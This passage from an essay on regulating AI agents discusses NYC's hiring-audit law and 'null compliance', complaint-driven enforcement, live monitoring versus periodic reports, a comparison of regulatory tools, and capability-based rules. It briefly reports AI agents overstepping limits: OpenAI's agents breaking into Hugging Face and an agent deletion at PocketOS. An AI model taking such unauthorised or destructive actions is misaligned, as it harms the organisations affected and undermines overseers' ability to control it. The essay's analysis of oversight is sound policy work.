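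To test whether employers complied, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that more than 370 employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say, conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that never uses such tools or one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The flaw is that the law lets employers decide whether it covers them and doesn't require them to tell anyone what they decided.

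Employers may also have a reason not to publish their results. A published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fines start at up to $500 per violation and rise to at most $1,500. The fines can accumulate daily, but only if the city notices the violation.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests that it often didn't. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools didn't reach the right department. When the department reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

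The flaw here is that enforcement relies on complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them, so they can't complain about it, and an agency that waits for complaints will conclude that little is wrong. The same would be true of agents, because a small supplier whose invoice waits three days longer than a large supplier's has no way of knowing that an agent caused the delay.

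One remedy is to make companies that claim an exemption declare it. The EU does this by requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they claim are not high-risk. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty. National authorities can ask to see the assessment behind a claim, so they can check a sample of the exemptions. They would still miss companies that don't realise their system has a listed use, such as the one whose manager connected an agent to the recruitment inbox.

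### Can regulators learn from past failures?

Most supervision happens after a failure. The company reports it, the regulator finds out why it happened, and other companies learn how to avoid it. Reed and colleagues argue that this process teaches little about agents. An agent can't reliably explain why it acted, and it may act differently in a similar case. A regulator can therefore identify a breach without learning whether the same agent, or a similar one, is likely to repeat it.

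The argument holds for single failures but is too pessimistic about large numbers of them. As Li and colleagues' tests showed, agents' failures can be concentrated in particular tasks, and agents built on one model tend to share its weaknesses. An agent's error rate on a certain kind of document may be fairly stable even when its next action is unpredictable.

A regulator is well placed to find such patterns because it can combine evidence from many companies. Suppose 50 companies use the same model to pay invoices, and each finds 12 wrong payments in a month, three of them caused by the model misreading credit notes. Each company might put its three errors down to chance, but a regulator would see that misread credit notes caused 150 of the 600 errors. A new version of the model could remove the fault or introduce another, so the regulator has to collect and publish the evidence quickly.

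Reed and colleagues want reviewers to have an agent's logs, test results and documentation while it is running, with clear routes for raising problems and possibly the authority to suspend it. They accept that only automation could handle this much information. The Mills Review likewise recommended that the FCA develop its own AI agents for supervision, which would look for problems spreading through shared models and cloud services.

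Sending regulators live data on AI agents is difficult because of the volume. If 1,000 companies each sent a regulator live data on 40,000 agent actions a month, the regulator would receive 40 million records a month. An AI monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 40,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 6,700 hours a month, the work of about 42 people. The regulator would also hold many companies' confidential data, which attackers would want.

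Companies might also rely on the regulator to catch their mistakes. For most agents, a regulator would probably do better with monthly counts of actions, errors and stoppages, in a standard format, and the right to demand traces when the counts look unusual. Reading 1,000 such reports at ten minutes each would take one person about a month. Live data makes more sense where agents at different firms can affect one another within minutes, as in financial trading. Reed and colleagues warn that agents with similar training may all react in the same way and move a market without anyone having planned it. No single firm could detect this from its own records.

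Their remedies for the supply chain face other obstacles. They doubt that regulators have the expertise to analyse what large AI providers would tell them, and suggest requiring the providers to do the analysis themselves. The providers have the right staff, but they would be reporting on risks from their own products, so someone independent would need to check the results. Many providers are also foreign, and their governments may object to another country's rules. If every national regulator extended its rules to the same provider, it could face contradictory demands.

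Reed and colleagues point out that more disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for faults. If a European bank's monitoring finds that its lending agent is biased, the evidence could make the bank liable under financial, data protection and AI law at once, so the bank may prefer not to check. The July amendment offers limited protection. When the AI Office and the enforcers of the EU's Digital Services Act deal with the same platform, each may use information gathered under the other's law only if the company agrees. Extending that protection would encourage companies to report, but it would also let some avoid penalties they deserve.

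### Comparing the tools

Live data is one of several tools a regulator can use:

| Tool | What the regulator gains | Main weakness with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A list of who uses which agents, and for what | Companies that think they are exempt stay off it |
| Prior approval | Evidence before the agent can harm anyone | The vendor may replace the approved version within weeks |
| Sandbox (a supervised trial) | Early experience of a new use | Volunteers may be more careful than other companies |
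| Live data | Early warning, and patterns across companies | False alarms and a need for many specialist staff |
| Inspection | Access to traces, settings and people | Covers a few companies at a time |
| Incident reporting | The causes of real failures | Companies may not notice a failure, or may not admit it |
| Power to halt | An end to continuing harm | An order takes days, while an agent can do damage in seconds |

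Prior approval works best when a machine has a fixed task. Britain plans to approve self-driving vehicles against the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and an approved vehicle will keep doing the same job. But a company can give a general-purpose agent a new tool and a new job in an afternoon. A regulator could instead approve limits on the agent, such as a payment cap, and let the company change the model as long as those limits stay in place.

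Sandboxes are more useful for writing rules than for enforcing them. The EU amendment lets the AI Office run one for the systems it supervises, with priority access for smaller companies. A regulator that watches ten companies introduce recruitment agents would learn which records to ask for, but not how often agents fail at companies that didn't volunteer.

Incident reporting takes few resources, and regulators in many industries already depend on it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. But OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A reporting deadline does little if a company can't tell when its agent has failed, so a regulator should also check how companies detect failures. It could ask them to plant failures deliberately, as the invented company did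 to test its clerks.

Italy's data protection authority used the power to halt against AI in March 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT over its handling of personal data. OpenAI restored the service there about a month later after making changes. A regulator can stop a continuing practice this way, but not a sudden failure such as the deletion at PocketOS. For sudden failures, the regulator has to require the company to have its own means of stopping the agent, and then inspect the records of the company's drills.

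A regulator with little money would probably achieve the most by combining three measures: a short register with declared exemptions, compulsory incident reports, and surprise inspections of a few companies. Each makes up for a weakness in another. Inspectors can use the register to decide where to go, and inspections reveal incidents that companies did not report. Under its law, New York kept no general register and carried out few inspections.

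### Should agents have their own rules?

The first argument for technology-neutral rules is that agents are hard to define. Experts don't agree on a definition, and a company could avoid an "agent law" by redesigning or renaming its software. People who unfairly lose a job or a loan also suffer the same harm whether an agent, an older algorithm or a manager made the decision. Finally, rules written for a specific technology become outdated. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the solutions in an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress and a lack of consensus.

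Supporters of agent-specific rules reply that supposedly neutral laws contain hidden assumptions, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue about the AI Act. The Future Society, a think tank that Nannini and colleagues cite, predicted that the Act's technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". General duties also leave companies unsure about practical matters, such as whether an agent needs its own login or how quickly someone must stop it.

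Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users may encounter content that other users have generated or shared. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigated X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine how X had handled the risk of users seeing them. According to Reed and colleagues, it could not examine how the standalone Grok service created them. The Act didn't name a technology, but it was written for a particular kind of business. A law that named chatbots might have covered Grok but not the next kind of product.

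A better trigger is what the software can do. A rule could apply to any system that can spend an organisation's money, change its records or make commitments in its name without a person's prior approval. It would require a named owner, a log of every such action, limits on the system's actions enforced outside the model, and a tested way to stop it. The rule would apply whether or not the system was called an "agent", and an inspector could check whether a system was covered by looking at its permissions. Nannini and colleagues similarly think a provider's first task is to list everything the agent does to the outside world, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

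The rule would also cover some conventional software, such as a payroll program that pays staff on a schedule without anyone approving each payment. Most such programs already have an owner, a log and a limit, so compliance should cost little. A regulator would still need to set a minimum amount or level of harm to exclude trivial cases. Details that change quickly, such as how to test for prompt injection, belong in guidance, which a regulator can revise without waiting for a legislature.
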